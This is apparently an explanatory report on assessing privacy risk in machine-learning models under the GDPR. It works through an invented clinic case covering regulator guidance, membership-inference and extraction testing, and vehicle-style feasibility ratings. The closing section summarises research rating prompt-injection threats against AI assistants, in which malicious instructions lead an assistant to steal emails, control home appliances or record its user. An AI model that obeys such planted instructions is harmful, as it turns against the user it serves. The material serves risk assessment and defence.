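- the design measures that make identification less likely, with the threat model and risk assessments behind them
- measures taken later in the model's life
- evidence of resistance to attacks, including who tested the model, when, how and with what results
- what the developer told users of the model about the remaining risks

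If the regulator can't confirm from this that the measures were effective, it may find that the controller has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance, even without showing that anyone has extracted data.

### The CNIL's procedure

The CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) turns the opinion into a procedure for providers, the organisations that develop models. According to the CNIL, a provider must analyse every model it trains on a database containing personal data. The clinic trained its own model, so it is the provider.

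The provider first looks for signs that the model has memorised personal data. The right-hand column gives invented answers for the clinic.

| Sign | Why it matters | Clinic's model |
|---|---|---|
| Precise, identifying training data | Leaked details point to a person | Yes: dates of birth and postcodes |
| Rare or unusual records | Models tend to memorise them first | Yes: a few teenage patients |
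| Duplicate records | Models tend to memorise these first too | No: one record per patient |
| Many parameters for the amount of data | The model can learn individual details | No: a small model |
| Overfitting | The model fits its training data too closely | Slight |
| No formal privacy guarantee in training, such as differential privacy | Nothing limits one record's influence | Yes |
| Personal data used to adjust an existing model | The model can memorise data at this stage too | Does not apply |
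| Outputs that resemble training data | The model may repeat what it memorised | No: only a prediction and a score |
| Successful attacks on similar models | The same methods may work here | Yes: published membership inference attacks |

A single sign can be enough to require attack tests, in which the provider tries to extract personal data from its own model. In one of the CNIL's examples, which is close to the clinic's case, a model predicts lung cancer from patients' locations, medical histories and habits, but some areas have few patients in the data. An attacker might use the model's scores to find out whether one of those patients has cancer, so the CNIL considers the rare records sufficient reason to test. A model that shows no signs may still have memorised personal data.

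The CNIL expects most models to need attack tests and recommends starting with the easiest attacks. If an attack succeeds, the provider works out what type of data it exposed and then decides whether to stop or continue.

The CNIL illustrates this choice with a hospital that builds a language model to help write medical reports. The hospital trains the model on public text, then fine-tunes it on patients' reports with the direct identifiers removed. In tests, simple queries to the model extract personal data that came from the public text. The hospital can stop there and assume that the patients' reports are just as easy to extract, or it can run stronger attacks to find out how likely the reports are to leak. The GDPR applies either way, but the hospital may need different safeguards for public text and confidential reports.

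The clinic has the same choice. If membership inference works and the clinic stops testing, it has to assume that whole records are as easy to extract as the fact that someone was in the training data. This is cautious, but it gives Threat B the same likelihood as Threat A, which does not help the clinic rank them. With further tests, the clinic could estimate a separate likelihood for each threat in its DPIA.

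If the likelihood of extraction is more than insignificant, the GDPR applies to the provider and to everyone else who handles or uses the model. They must have a lawful reason to process the data, inform the people concerned, respect their rights and keep the model secure. If the provider concludes that the model is anonymous, it must keep the evidence, and the CNIL recommends checking regularly whether the model is still anonymous in light of new attacks.

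If someone later extracts personal data from a supposedly anonymous model, the provider may have to report a breach to the CNIL within 72 hours. The provider may escape liability if its analysis was sound, the new attack was unforeseeable and it responded properly. In serious cases, the CNIL may still require the provider to retrain or withdraw the model.

### Putting a system around the model

A provider whose model fails the test can still build a system around it that prevents the extraction of personal data. Users must have no way to access or copy the model through the system. The provider can also restrict who uses the system, change its outputs, encrypt the model and log access. The provider must run attack tests on the system, and the CNIL suggests including attempts to access the model through it.

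If the likelihood of extracting personal data from a system is insignificant, use of the system may fall outside the GDPR. The model inside it remains personal data, so the GDPR still applies when a provider gives the model to another company, even one that plans to build such a system. The CNIL recommends that providers of these systems share enough documentation for users to check that the likelihood is insignificant. Contracts that forbid attacks can support technical measures but cannot replace them.

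### Later law on who can identify a person

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, returned to this question in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (*EDPS v SRB*, 2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It sent 1,104 comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes instead of names, and kept the key to the codes. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) found that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte might receive their data.

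The Court held that coded data are not always personal data for everyone. The comments remained personal data for the SRB, which had the key, but might not be for Deloitte if it could not undo the coding or identify the commenters in another way, such as by comparing the comments with other data. The SRB's duty to inform people arose when it collected the comments, so it did not depend on whether they were personal data for Deloitte.

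The Court was applying the EU institutions' equivalent of the GDPR, which courts have to interpret consistently with the GDPR. The judgment did not concern trained models, but by analogy, a supplier that holds the clinic's model file and knows nothing about its patients might be able to argue that the file is not personal data in its hands. The clinic could not rely on this argument if the file might reach someone who can identify patients. The Court noted that data can become personal when a controller makes them available to such a person, and are then personal for the controller too.

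The Court also repeated that the risk of identification is insignificant if identification is illegal or impossible in practice, for instance because it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour. Read literally, the first condition could excuse a model that leaks a lot of personal data, since accessing medical records without authorisation is usually illegal. The CNIL's procedure largely rules out that argument, because it requires the provider to consider people who should not have access.

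In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data so that data would not be personal for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. The EDPB and EDPS objected that the change went beyond the Court's case law and would significantly narrow the definition (Privacy Laws & Business, *EDPB and EDPS on EU Digital Omnibus*). In October 2026 the member states agreed to keep the current definition and add wording on pseudonymisation (White, 2026, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The European Parliament had not yet agreed its position, so negotiations on a final text could not begin.

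The member states also refused to let the Commission specify when pseudonymised data fall outside the GDPR. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticises the refusal because it leaves regulators to define the scope of the law they enforce. For now, the clinic has to use the existing definition.

### The clinic's model, behind an interface and as a file

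The clinic is considering whether to keep the model on its own server, where partners can only send queries, or publish the file for anyone to download.

| Factor | Behind the interface | Published file |
|---|---|---|
| Who could attack it | Partners' staff and intruders | Anyone |
| What they can use | Predictions and scores | The parameters, and unlimited predictions |
| What else they may know | Details of an acquaintance or patient | Anything that relatives, employers or insurers know |
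| Effort | A few queries, which the clinic can log | Unlimited attempts that nobody can log |
| If a new attack appears | The clinic can change or withdraw the system | The clinic can't recall the copies |

The EDPB and the CNIL both say that the analysis must consider direct access to the model, so the interface alone does not make the model anonymous. The clinic first has to test the model file itself. If membership inference works on some of the teenage patients, the model is personal data, and the clinic moves on to testing the system.

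Threat A takes only a few queries through the interface. In the invented figures used for the ranking, 8% of employees who tried it succeeded, a rate that would be hard to call insignificant. As things stand, the GDPR therefore applies to use of the system too.

The clinic could stop returning scores, remove the rarest records, retrain the model with added noise and test again. Limiting the number of queries would do little, because the employee is interested in only one person. Adding patients without HIV to the training data would not settle the legal question either, because an attacker could still learn that someone had been a patient at the clinic, which is personal data.

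If the new tests show that extraction is now very unlikely, use of the system might fall outside the GDPR with respect to the patients in the training data. The GDPR would still apply to the patient details that partners send in.

A published file is much harder to defend because the clinic would have to show that the model reveals nothing about any of the 10,000 patients, even to attackers who have the parameters, know some of the patients and can keep trying as methods improve. The model already fails a simple membership inference test, so publishing it would amount to disclosing health data.

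### No number for "insignificant"

Neither the EDPB nor the CNIL defines "insignificant" as a number. If the clinic's best attack exposes one patient in a thousand, the clinic can't look up whether that is low enough. The CNIL's examples show when to test and what to do if an attack succeeds, but they don't give a result that would pass. In *Between nuance and caution*, a commentary on EDPS v SRB, Stalla-Bourdillon warns against reducing the test to subjective case-by-case judgements that ignore established methods for de-identifying data.

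The main argument against a fixed number is that the same attack success rate poses different risks in different settings. An attack that exposes one patient in a thousand is a smaller threat if only ten supervised employees can try it than if anyone can. A fixed number could also become outdated as attacks improve, and it would depend on how testers measure success, which researchers dispute. The Court likewise held that circumstances determine whose ability to identify someone counts.

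Brännvall, Adomaitis and colleagues (2024), in *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project*, propose that a model has forgotten a record if nobody can do better than guess whether it was in the training data. This standard is clear, but it is stricter than the regulator's, which requires only an insignificant likelihood, and no set of tests can rule out every attack. In their experiment on a standard set of small images, they added noise aimed at the most vulnerable records. This cut the privacy risk by at least a factor of ten without loss of accuracy, but did not eliminate it.

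Regulators have good reason not to set one limit for every model, because the right limit depends on context, but they could still publish worked examples with test results they would accept. Until they do, the clinic should set its own limit before testing and record which attackers it considered and why it chose that limit. A regulator may still disagree with the limit, but it will be able to see that the clinic did not choose it to fit the results.

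## Measuring how often privacy attacks succeed

Before the clinic compares a test result with its limit, it has to decide how to count successes. A useful test counts false alarms as well as hits. If an attack called every patient a member, meaning someone whose record was in the training data, it would find all the members, but the attacker would learn nothing.

### Turning an attack into a number

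The clinic can test membership inference in four steps:

1. It picks 5,000 of its 10,000 patients at random and trains a copy of the model on their records. These patients are the members, and the other 5,000 are the non-members.
2. It runs all 10,000 records through the copy and gives each one a score. The simplest score is the model's confidence in the correct answer.
3. It sets a threshold and flags every record that scores above it as a member.
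4. It counts how many members and how many non-members it has flagged.

The true positive rate is the share of members that the attack flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both. Testers usually fix the false positive rate at a very low level and report the true positive rate at that level. *Measuring Privacy Risks*, guidance from Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, uses a false positive rate of 0.1% as its example.

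For the clinic, a false positive rate of 0.1% means flagging five of the 5,000 non-members. If the attack flags 250 members at the same threshold, its true positive rate is 5%. All the clinic's test results here are invented. Random guessing would flag members and non-members at the same rate, so this attack does 50 times better than guessing. The kitchen company's rule that membership inference must succeed less than 1% of the time also works as a limit on the true positive rate, but only if the company states the false positive rate. Otherwise, a tester could meet the limit by raising the threshold.

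Accuracy, the share of all records that an attack classifies correctly, is a poor substitute. Here is the same attack next to a careless one that flags far more people:

| Attack | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Accuracy | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 250 | 5 | 52% | 98% |
| Careless | 3,000 | 2,000 | 60% | 60% |

The careless attack is more accurate overall, but four in ten of the patients it flags were not in the training data. Patients flagged by the cautious attack almost certainly were, even though its overall accuracy is barely better than chance.

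Another common average, the area under the curve (AUC), has the same weakness. It is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, compared two attacks on a model that classifies small images. The simpler attack had the higher AUC, 0.60 against 0.56. But at a false positive rate of 0.1%, it found only 0.1% of the members, no better than guessing, while the other attack found 3.3%.

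The strongest attacks also account for how easy each record is to predict. A patient who has missed every appointment will get a confident prediction whether or not the model was trained on their record. The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2022, corrects for this. The attacker trains many "shadow models" that imitate the target, some with the record and some without it. This gives two ranges of scores for the record, and the attacker checks which one the target model's score fits better. Jebreel and Sánchez trained 256 shadow models for each version of the target they tested. An "offline" variant needs less computation because it trains only models without the record.

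In a small test, a high rate can be due to luck. Suppose an attack on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members flags three members and one non-member. Its true positive rate is three times its false positive rate, but someone who picked four people at random would get at least three members about 31% of the time. Preen and Smith (2025), in *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, propose a significance test to address this. They studied models that reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions, a common choice for tables like the clinic's. They found that some checks on a model's settings and structure take little computation and can identify risky models before anyone runs a computationally intensive attack. They stress that such checks can give a reason not to release a model but can't certify that it is safe.

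### Tools for running the tests

*ML Privacy Meter* (Murakonda and Shokri, 2020) presented an early tool of this kind for use in DPIAs. The tool simulates attackers with black-box or white-box access, gives every training record a risk score, and plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at each threshold. The clinic could use it to compare the risk of keeping its model behind an interface with the risk of publishing the model file. The tool measures a model's overall risk by the area under this curve (AUC), a metric that later researchers distrusted.

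*PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer toolkit from Meta. The toolkit separates attacks from analysis, so a tester can run a computationally intensive attack once and then try different thresholds and measures on the saved scores. It covers membership inference and extraction from language models.

In a demonstration, eight models were each trained on half of a set of 50,000 small images. One was then attacked with LiRA, using the other seven as shadow models. The target classified 97% of its training images correctly but only 85% of new ones. This gap is a sign of overfitting, which makes membership inference easier. The full attack reached an AUC of 0.61, and the offline variant reached 0.53.

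Melis and colleagues also report an "empirical epsilon", which is roughly the natural logarithm of the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. At a threshold that finds 1% of members, the full attack scored 2.37, meaning its true positive rate was about eleven times its false positive rate. The offline variant scored 1.11, or about three times. Differential privacy sets an upper limit on epsilon, but an attack gives only a lower limit, so a better attack might reveal more leakage. The estimate can also be too uncertain to use when there are few shadow models. For an attack that needs less computation, run with three shadow models, the 95% confidence interval was -0.75 to 1.76, which includes zero, or no leakage.

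Article 35 of the GDPR doesn't require a quantitative analysis of privacy risks, although Melis and colleagues say it does. The EDPB's template lets a controller use words instead of numbers, but test results like these could support the likelihood rating in a DPIA.

Training extra models is expensive for a developer with a large model or many versions to compare. In *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*, Dodd, Shilov and colleagues (2025) estimate LiRA's success without training any. They use the model's loss, which measures how wrong each prediction is. New records usually include some unusual ones with very high losses. If hardly any training records have such high losses, the model has probably memorised the unusual ones, which LiRA tends to find. For image models, they set a loss threshold that only 0.1% of training records exceed, measure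 the share of new records that exceed it, and convert that share into an estimate of LiRA's true positive rate.

Across ten image model designs and four datasets, the method's typical error was 3.6 percentage points, compared with 4.6 for an attack that trains only two extra models. For five language models, a variant based on the AUC had a typical error of 1.8 points. These errors are small enough for the method to distinguish a very leaky model from a fairly safe one. But if the clinic's true rate were 5%, an error of 3.6 points would put the estimate at 1.4% or 8.6%. The clinic could use the method to choose between versions of its model, then run a full attack on the version it wants to deploy.

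The CNIL's *PANAME* page says there is no standard framework for coding attack tests. In June 2025 the CNIL and three partners started an 18-month project to build a shared library of tests, and the CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)* (2026) invited organisations to try it. Without a standard, two testers can report different success rates for the same model, so each should state the attack used, the number of shadow models and the false positive rate.

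### What a flag means for one patient

The clinic's test had as many members as non-members. An attacker who wants to know which local people are patients faces many more non-members, so even a low false positive rate can produce many false alarms.

Suppose that 100,000 people could plausibly be patients and that 10,000 of them are members. With the invented rates of 5% and 0.1%, the attack flags 500 members and 90 of the 90,000 others, so about 85% of its flags are correct. If there were a million plausible patients and still 10,000 members, the attack would flag 500 members and 990 others, so only about 34% of its flags would be correct.

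The share of candidates who are members is the base rate, *p*. The share of flags that are right is called precision:

precision = (*p* × true positive rate) / (*p* × true positive rate + (1 − *p*) × false positive rate)

| Base rate | Members flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 10 | 98% |
| 10% | 500 | 90 | 85% |
| 1% | 500 | 990 | 34% |

The base rate depends on what the attacker already knows. It is much higher for an employee who has seen an acquaintance leave the clinic than for one who picks a name from the phone book.

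An attack with low precision can still do harm. At a base rate of 1%, a flag raises the chance that someone is a patient from 1% to 34%, and the attacker may suspect 990 people who are not patients of having HIV. The attacker learns very little when the attack doesn't flag someone. At a base rate of 10%, a person who isn't flagged still has a 9.6% chance of being a member.

Real attackers also find it harder to set the threshold. A tester knows who the members are and can choose a threshold that gives exactly the desired false positive rate, but an attacker has to estimate that threshold from shadow models. When Jebreel and Sánchez imitated this on image models trained to avoid overfitting, they aimed for a false positive rate of 0.001% and got 0.033% on average. Precision averaged 91% at a base rate of 10% and 67% at 1%, and varied widely between models.

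### Whether the attacks matter in practice

In *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, Domingo-Ferrer (2025) argues that most privacy attacks are less effective in the real world than the research literature suggests. In his example, Alice wants to know whether her neighbour Neil was in a model's training data. She knows a few details about him and finds that the data included a matching record. Unless the data cover the whole population, that record could belong to someone else with the same details, so Neil can plausibly deny that it is his. If the data do cover everyone, Alice already knew that Neil was in them. She could still learn something new, such as his income, but only if everyone who matches his details has a similar income.

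Domingo-Ferrer is also sceptical about reconstruction. An attacker could try to rebuild a table by running membership inference on every possible record, but the number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable. An attacker who uses another method and lacks the original data has no clear way to tell whether a reconstructed record is real. This is a reason for the clinic to give Threat B, reconstruction from the model file, a low success probability.

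Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, make a similar case from published results. They reviewed 13 attacks in 61 combinations of attack and dataset, and set four conditions for an attack to be effective:

| Condition | How the review checks it | Number that met it |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't overfit | Accuracy on training data is at most 10 points higher than on new data | 10 of the 37 combinations with enough information |
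| The model is good enough to use | Accuracy is within 5% of the best known | 12 of the 50 combinations with enough information |
| Flags are reliable | Precision is at least 95% at a base rate of 10% | 16 of 61 combinations |
| The attack is affordable | It needs at most one extra model and no costly method of inference | 5 of 13 attacks |

No combination met all four conditions. A fifth condition is that the data must allow an attacker to learn something sensitive with certainty. Jebreel and colleagues conclude that membership inference is a weak threat under realistic conditions, and that defences such as differential privacy may reduce accuracy for little benefit.

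Jebreel and Sánchez's experiments support part of this argument. On a standard set of small images, LiRA's true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% was 10.3% against an overfitted model. Better training reduced it to 2.7%, and starting from a model already trained on other images reduced it to 0.5%. The model's accuracy on new images also rose, from 93.6% to 94.1% and then 97.0%. The clinic should therefore try to reduce overfitting before it considers a defence that makes predictions worse.

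These three papers are not independent. Domingo-Ferrer wrote the 2025 paper alone and co-wrote both 2026 papers, and all the authors work at the same Catalan university. The 2025 paper also cites as evidence the review, which was then unpublished. The experiments add new data, but the papers represent one research group's view.

Their argument is also weaker for the clinic than for most organisations. Domingo-Ferrer accepts that membership reveals a diagnosis if everyone in the training data has the same disease, and the review mentions HIV. Plausible deniability doesn't help much when the attacker knows a patient's date of birth, postcode and appointment history, because few other people would match. The review would also class the clinic's invented attack as unreliable, since its precision is 85% at a base rate of 10%. But an employee who is 85% sure that an acquaintance has HIV can do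 a lot of harm. The cost condition excludes any attack that needs two or more extra models. This is reasonable for a large model but not for the clinic's small one, because training a hundred copies of it might cost very little.

Average rates can also hide the people at most risk. *Risk-Equalized Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) cites evidence that attacks succeed more often against outliers and minorities. The clinic's 5% could mean that the attack finds 80 of its 100 most unusual patients (80%) and 420 of the other 9,900 (about 4%). The clinic should therefore report separate rates for groups such as its teenage patients. But it should not rely on one run to decide which individuals to protect, because Jebreel and Sánchez found that repeated runs of LiRA flagged different records at very low false positive rates.

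A low success rate can also become outdated. According to *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), Carlini and colleagues showed in 2022 that the standard attack of the time substantially underestimated leakage. Dodd and colleagues add that attacks tend to work better with more shadow models, and cite work on language models in which success was still rising at 256 shadow models.

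Membership inference can also indicate vulnerability to more serious attacks. *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) describes it as the simplest meaningful privacy attack, and therefore the easiest way to detect problems that could allow reconstruction or extraction. An attacker who can reliably reconstruct a patient's record from a model also learns that the record was in the training data, so a model that resisted every possible membership attack should resist reconstruction too. However, a low measured success rate covers only the attacks the tester tried.

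### Extraction from language models

The kitchen company also has to test its chatbot for extraction. A tester usually gives the model the start of a training passage and checks whether it produces the rest. Researchers commonly use 50 tokens (words or parts of words) as the prompt and the next 50 as the target, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026).

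Melis and colleagues ran this test on Pythia-12B, an open language model, with 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron. The model reproduced the target for 4.9% of the emails when it always output the most likely next token, and for 2% when it sampled at random from the 40 most likely tokens.

An attacker who tries repeatedly can extract more than a single attempt would suggest. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success, the probability of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 1% chance per attempt, an attacker has about a 10% chance of success after ten attempts and about a 63% chance after a hundred. In the test with random choices, 6.8% of the emails had more than a 1% chance per attempt. An extraction rate therefore means little unless the tester also reports the number of attempts. Limiting queries can help against this threat, though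 not against Threat A.

Repetition in the training data matters even more in some tests. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) added 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each appearing between one and 50 times, to the data used to fine-tune four small language models. They then gave the models the text that came before each address or number and checked whether the models produced it.

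Llama-3.2-1B produced 16% of the details that had appeared five times, 64% of those that had appeared ten times and 95% of those that had appeared 20 times. Gemma-3-1B produced almost none of the details that had appeared up to ten times, but 62% of those that had appeared 50 times. To check that repetition was the cause, Noor and colleagues tested another model, Gemma-2-2B, using the same 50 details at every level of repetition. It produced none after one appearance, 36% after five and 90% after ten. Giving the models ten attempts instead of one barely changed the overall pattern.

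Part of the training taught the models to pick out personal details from text, which may have made extraction easier than from an ordinary chatbot. Even so, a customer whose email address appears in ten complaints to the kitchen company is probably at much greater risk than one who wrote once. The company should remove repeated details before it fine-tunes the model.

Differential privacy prevented every extraction in the experiment, both in 9,600 single-attempt tests and in tests with ten attempts. Noor and colleagues caution that other attacks might still work. The protection also reduced Llama's accuracy from 79% to 47% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

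The experiment also shows why a membership test can't replace an extraction test. On Gemma-3-1B without differential privacy, a recent membership attack had an AUC of 0.51, barely better than guessing, even though an attacker could extract most of the details the model had been trained on 50 times. Across the models, membership scores were also poor at predicting which details an attacker could extract.

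Extraction tests can produce false alarms too. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) examines a test that got a language model to reproduce a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. The same method worked for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made long after the model's training data ended, so success did not show that the model had memorised anything. A tester should therefore run the same test on similar text from outside the training data, just as a membership test includes non-members.

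A company can't safely use a general figure instead of running its own test, because published estimates vary widely. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences.

### Using a measured rate in a risk score

The clinic can use a measured rate as the success probability in its ranking. The original calculation used an assumed rate of 10% for Threat A, membership inference by a partner's employee. If the clinic replaces this with a measured 5%, the score for Threat A falls from 160 to 80. Threat A still ranks second, between theft at 360 and reconstruction at 48.

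But the 5% applies only to people who are members. If just one in ten of the acquaintances that employees look up is a member, the attack correctly exposes a diagnosis in only 0.5% of attempts. Threat A's score then drops to 8, which puts it last. The clinic should use 5% if its estimate of the chance that someone tries counted only attempts against members, and 0.5% if it counted every attempt.

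The success rate and the feasibility estimate also have to describe the same attack. The clinic assumed that 80% of employees who try the attack have what they need, which is plausible if they only have to submit a record and read the score. Far fewer could train shadow models on similar patient records, as LiRA requires. If the 5% success rate comes from LiRA, the clinic should lower its feasibility estimate or repeat the test with a simpler attack that an ordinary employee could run.

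No test of the model can show how many employees will try the attack or how much harm a disclosure would do. The clinic also can't reuse the 5% for its other threats. It would need a separate reconstruction test for Threat B and a review of its storage security for Threat C.

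## Feasibility ratings from vehicle security, applied to AI assistants

The clinic guessed that 80% of the people who try Threat A have what the attack needs, against 10% for Threat C. Carmakers judge feasibility more systematically, because a United Nations regulation makes a cybersecurity risk assessment a condition for approving a new type of vehicle. The standard ISO/SAE 21434, from 2021, sets out a method called threat analysis and risk assessment. In outline, as Breier and Hou (2026) describe it in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, the assessor:

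1. lists the assets, meaning anything worth protecting (for the clinic, the training table would be one)
2. describes threat scenarios, or ways someone could compromise an asset
3. rates the impact of the resulting damage as negligible, moderate, major or severe
4. traces the attack paths, which are the sequences of steps that lead to each threat scenario
5. rates the feasibility of each path as very low, low, medium or high
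6. combines impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5
7. decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk

The assessor rates the impact on road users, not the manufacturer, in terms of safety, money, operation and privacy. This makes the standard closer to data protection law than many security methods are. If several attack paths lead to the same threat scenario, the standard suggests using the most feasible one.

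### The points behind a feasibility rating

The standard leaves the feasibility method open and gives three examples. The simplest rates attacks only by where the attacker has to be. An attack over a network has high feasibility, and one that needs physical access has very low feasibility. The most detailed example adds up points for five factors to estimate "attack potential", the effort an attack requires.

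| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

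More points mean a harder attack. A total of 0 to 13 gives high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

The assessor can look up the risk value in a matrix. In the standard's example matrix, high feasibility gives a risk value of 5 for a severe impact and 4 for a major one. With very low feasibility, the values are 2 and 1. The standard also has an example formula for the risk value, R = 1 + I × F, where I and F are numerical values for the impact and feasibility ratings. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) uses an I × F of 4 for a severe impact with high feasibility, which gives an R of 5. For a severe impact with low feasibility, I × F is 2 and R is 3.

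### Threats A and C in points

The clinic can score its threats with the same five factors. Threat A, membership inference by a partner's employee, has two paths. The employee can read the model's confidence score directly or train shadow models first. Threat C, theft of the training table, also has two paths. An outsider can break into the storage, or a former employee can use a password that still works. The scores are invented.

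| Factor | A: read the score | A: shadow models | C: outsider | C: old password |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Expertise | 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the item | 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Window of opportunity | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 7 | 18 | 21 | 8 |
| Feasibility | High | Medium | Low | High |

Each threat takes the feasibility rating of its most feasible attack path, so both threats are rated high. If the clinic rates the disclosure of an HIV diagnosis as severe, both get a risk value of 5.

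The clinic can easily break this tie by cancelling old passwords. The outsider's path then determines the feasibility of Threat C, which falls to low, reducing the risk value to 3. The theft would still rate "Very high" on the EDPS matrix.

Theft now ranks below membership inference, although it was clearly ahead when the clinic used percentages. This is partly because the points don't cover whether anyone will try the attack or how often it succeeds. The easy version of Threat A scores 7 whether it exposes one patient in ten or one in a thousand. The impact rating is also the same for one exposed patient and 10,000 once both count as severe. The clinic could list its measured success rate alongside the rating, but the standard's example gives no rule for combining them.

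### How much depends on the assumed attacker

Breier and Hou show that one attack can receive any of the four feasibility ratings. In their example, an attacker disturbs a car's control unit with electromagnetic pulses. The first attacker to develop the method needs up to six months, and the attack scores 27 points (very low feasibility). Someone who follows the published method on their own car scores 11 (high feasibility). The score is 15 (medium) for an attacker with a repair workshop's limited access and 21 (low) for a stranger with little time at the car. If the impact is major, the risk value for the same car ranges from 1 to 4.

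They also cite criticism from within the industry that the method produces inconsistent results, partly because analysts interpret "window of opportunity" very differently. Changing the feasibility rule can also change the result. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) rates feasibility by adding up only two attributes and gives a spoofed Bluetooth signal a risk value of 3, compared with 4 in the standard's example.

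Breier and Hou's solution is to rate a known attack by the effort needed to copy it. This matters for machine learning, where researchers often publish their code. The clinic scored the shadow-model attack as if the employee had to work it out alone. With a ready-made toolkit, elapsed time might drop from 4 points to 1 and expertise from 6 to 3. That would lower the total from 18 to 12 and make the feasibility rating high.

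A protection also counts toward a feasibility rating only when there is evidence that it works. Threat C's low rating assumes that an outsider would need an expert's skill and several weeks to get past the clinic's storage security. If nobody has tested that security, the clinic should score the theft as if it were easier.

Some paths can be ranked without points. Breier and Hou define one path as "dominating" another if it can cause at least as much damage and is no harder on any of the five factors. If the clinic keeps the model file and the training table in the same badly protected folder, stealing the table dominates Threat B, reconstructing the data from the model file, so the clinic should secure the folder first.

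### Ratings for users of AI assistants

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) adapted the car security standard to assistants built on language models. They rated threats to people who used Google's Gemini assistants in early 2025 to manage email, calendars and home appliances. All the threats involved malicious instructions that make the assistant act against its user.

The rating for AI assistants uses versions of the vehicle standard's five factors and adds a sixth, how much the user has to do for the attack to work. Each factor is scored from 0 to 3, and a higher score means an easier attack, the reverse of the vehicle standard.

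| Factor | Score of 0 | Score of 3 | Typical threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Restricted tools, such as Pegasus spyware | Laptop or smartphone | 3 |
| Expertise | A group of data scientists | Layman | 2 |
| Window of opportunity | About once a year | Any time | 3 |
| Knowledge | How the assistant works internally | Public information or none | 2 |
| Preparation time | Up to a year | Less than a day | 3 |
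| User interaction | Extensive | None | 2 |

The typical scores add up to 15, and their average of 2.5 falls in the top band, "very likely", which starts at 2.4. Nassi and colleagues call this average "likelihood", but it mostly measures feasibility, because none of the factors covers how many people would want to carry out the attack.

An earlier method for cars, HEAVENS, also scores factors from 0 to 3 with equal weights. According to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), it normalises the scores instead of adding them up, so that assessors can include extra factors. The drawback is that a single serious obstacle has little effect on the rating. An attack that takes eight months to prepare but is otherwise as easy as possible would average 2.5 on the scale for assistants, which is still "very likely", but would score 19, or medium, under the car standard.

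Impact is the highest of four ratings, for money, daily operations, safety and privacy. The privacy scale has five levels:

| Privacy impact | What happens to the user |
|---|---|
| Negligible | No effect on privacy |
| Minor | Non-sensitive data leak, such as photos already on a social network |
| Moderate | The attacker learns the user's neighbourhood or town |
| Severe | Important information leaks, such as calendar events |
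| Critical | Sensitive data leak, such as emails or passwords, or the attacker records the user live |

The scale measures harm to the user, as a DPIA should, but its ratings don't vary with who the user is. Finding out someone's town is always rated "moderate", even though Nassi and colleagues name a spouse as someone who might want to know it. The harm could be far worse for a person hiding from a violent partner, and the vulnerability criterion in Barberá's method would reflect that.

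A matrix combines likelihood and impact into one of six risk levels. Nassi and colleagues rated 14 threats:

| Risk | Threats |
|---|---|
| Critical | Live video of the user, opening the user's windows, theft of emails, a self-spreading attack |
| Very high | Theft of meeting details, phishing |
| High | Abusive content, switching on the boiler, switching lights on or off, locating the user |
| Medium | Spam, deleting calendar events, downloading a file |
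| Low | Disinformation |

The paper reports that 73% of the threats are high risk or above, but its own list gives 10 out of 14, or 71%. The risk rating for disinformation also looks inconsistent. The paper rates its impact as minor, the same as for spam, and that rating should have made the risk medium.

Thirteen of the 14 threats are rated "very likely", and phishing is one step lower because the user has to hand over information. Impact therefore determines nearly all of the ranking. But the main finding doesn't depend on the narrow margin above 2.4. If every threat scored one point less on one factor, the four critical risks would drop to very high, but the same ten threats would still be high or above.

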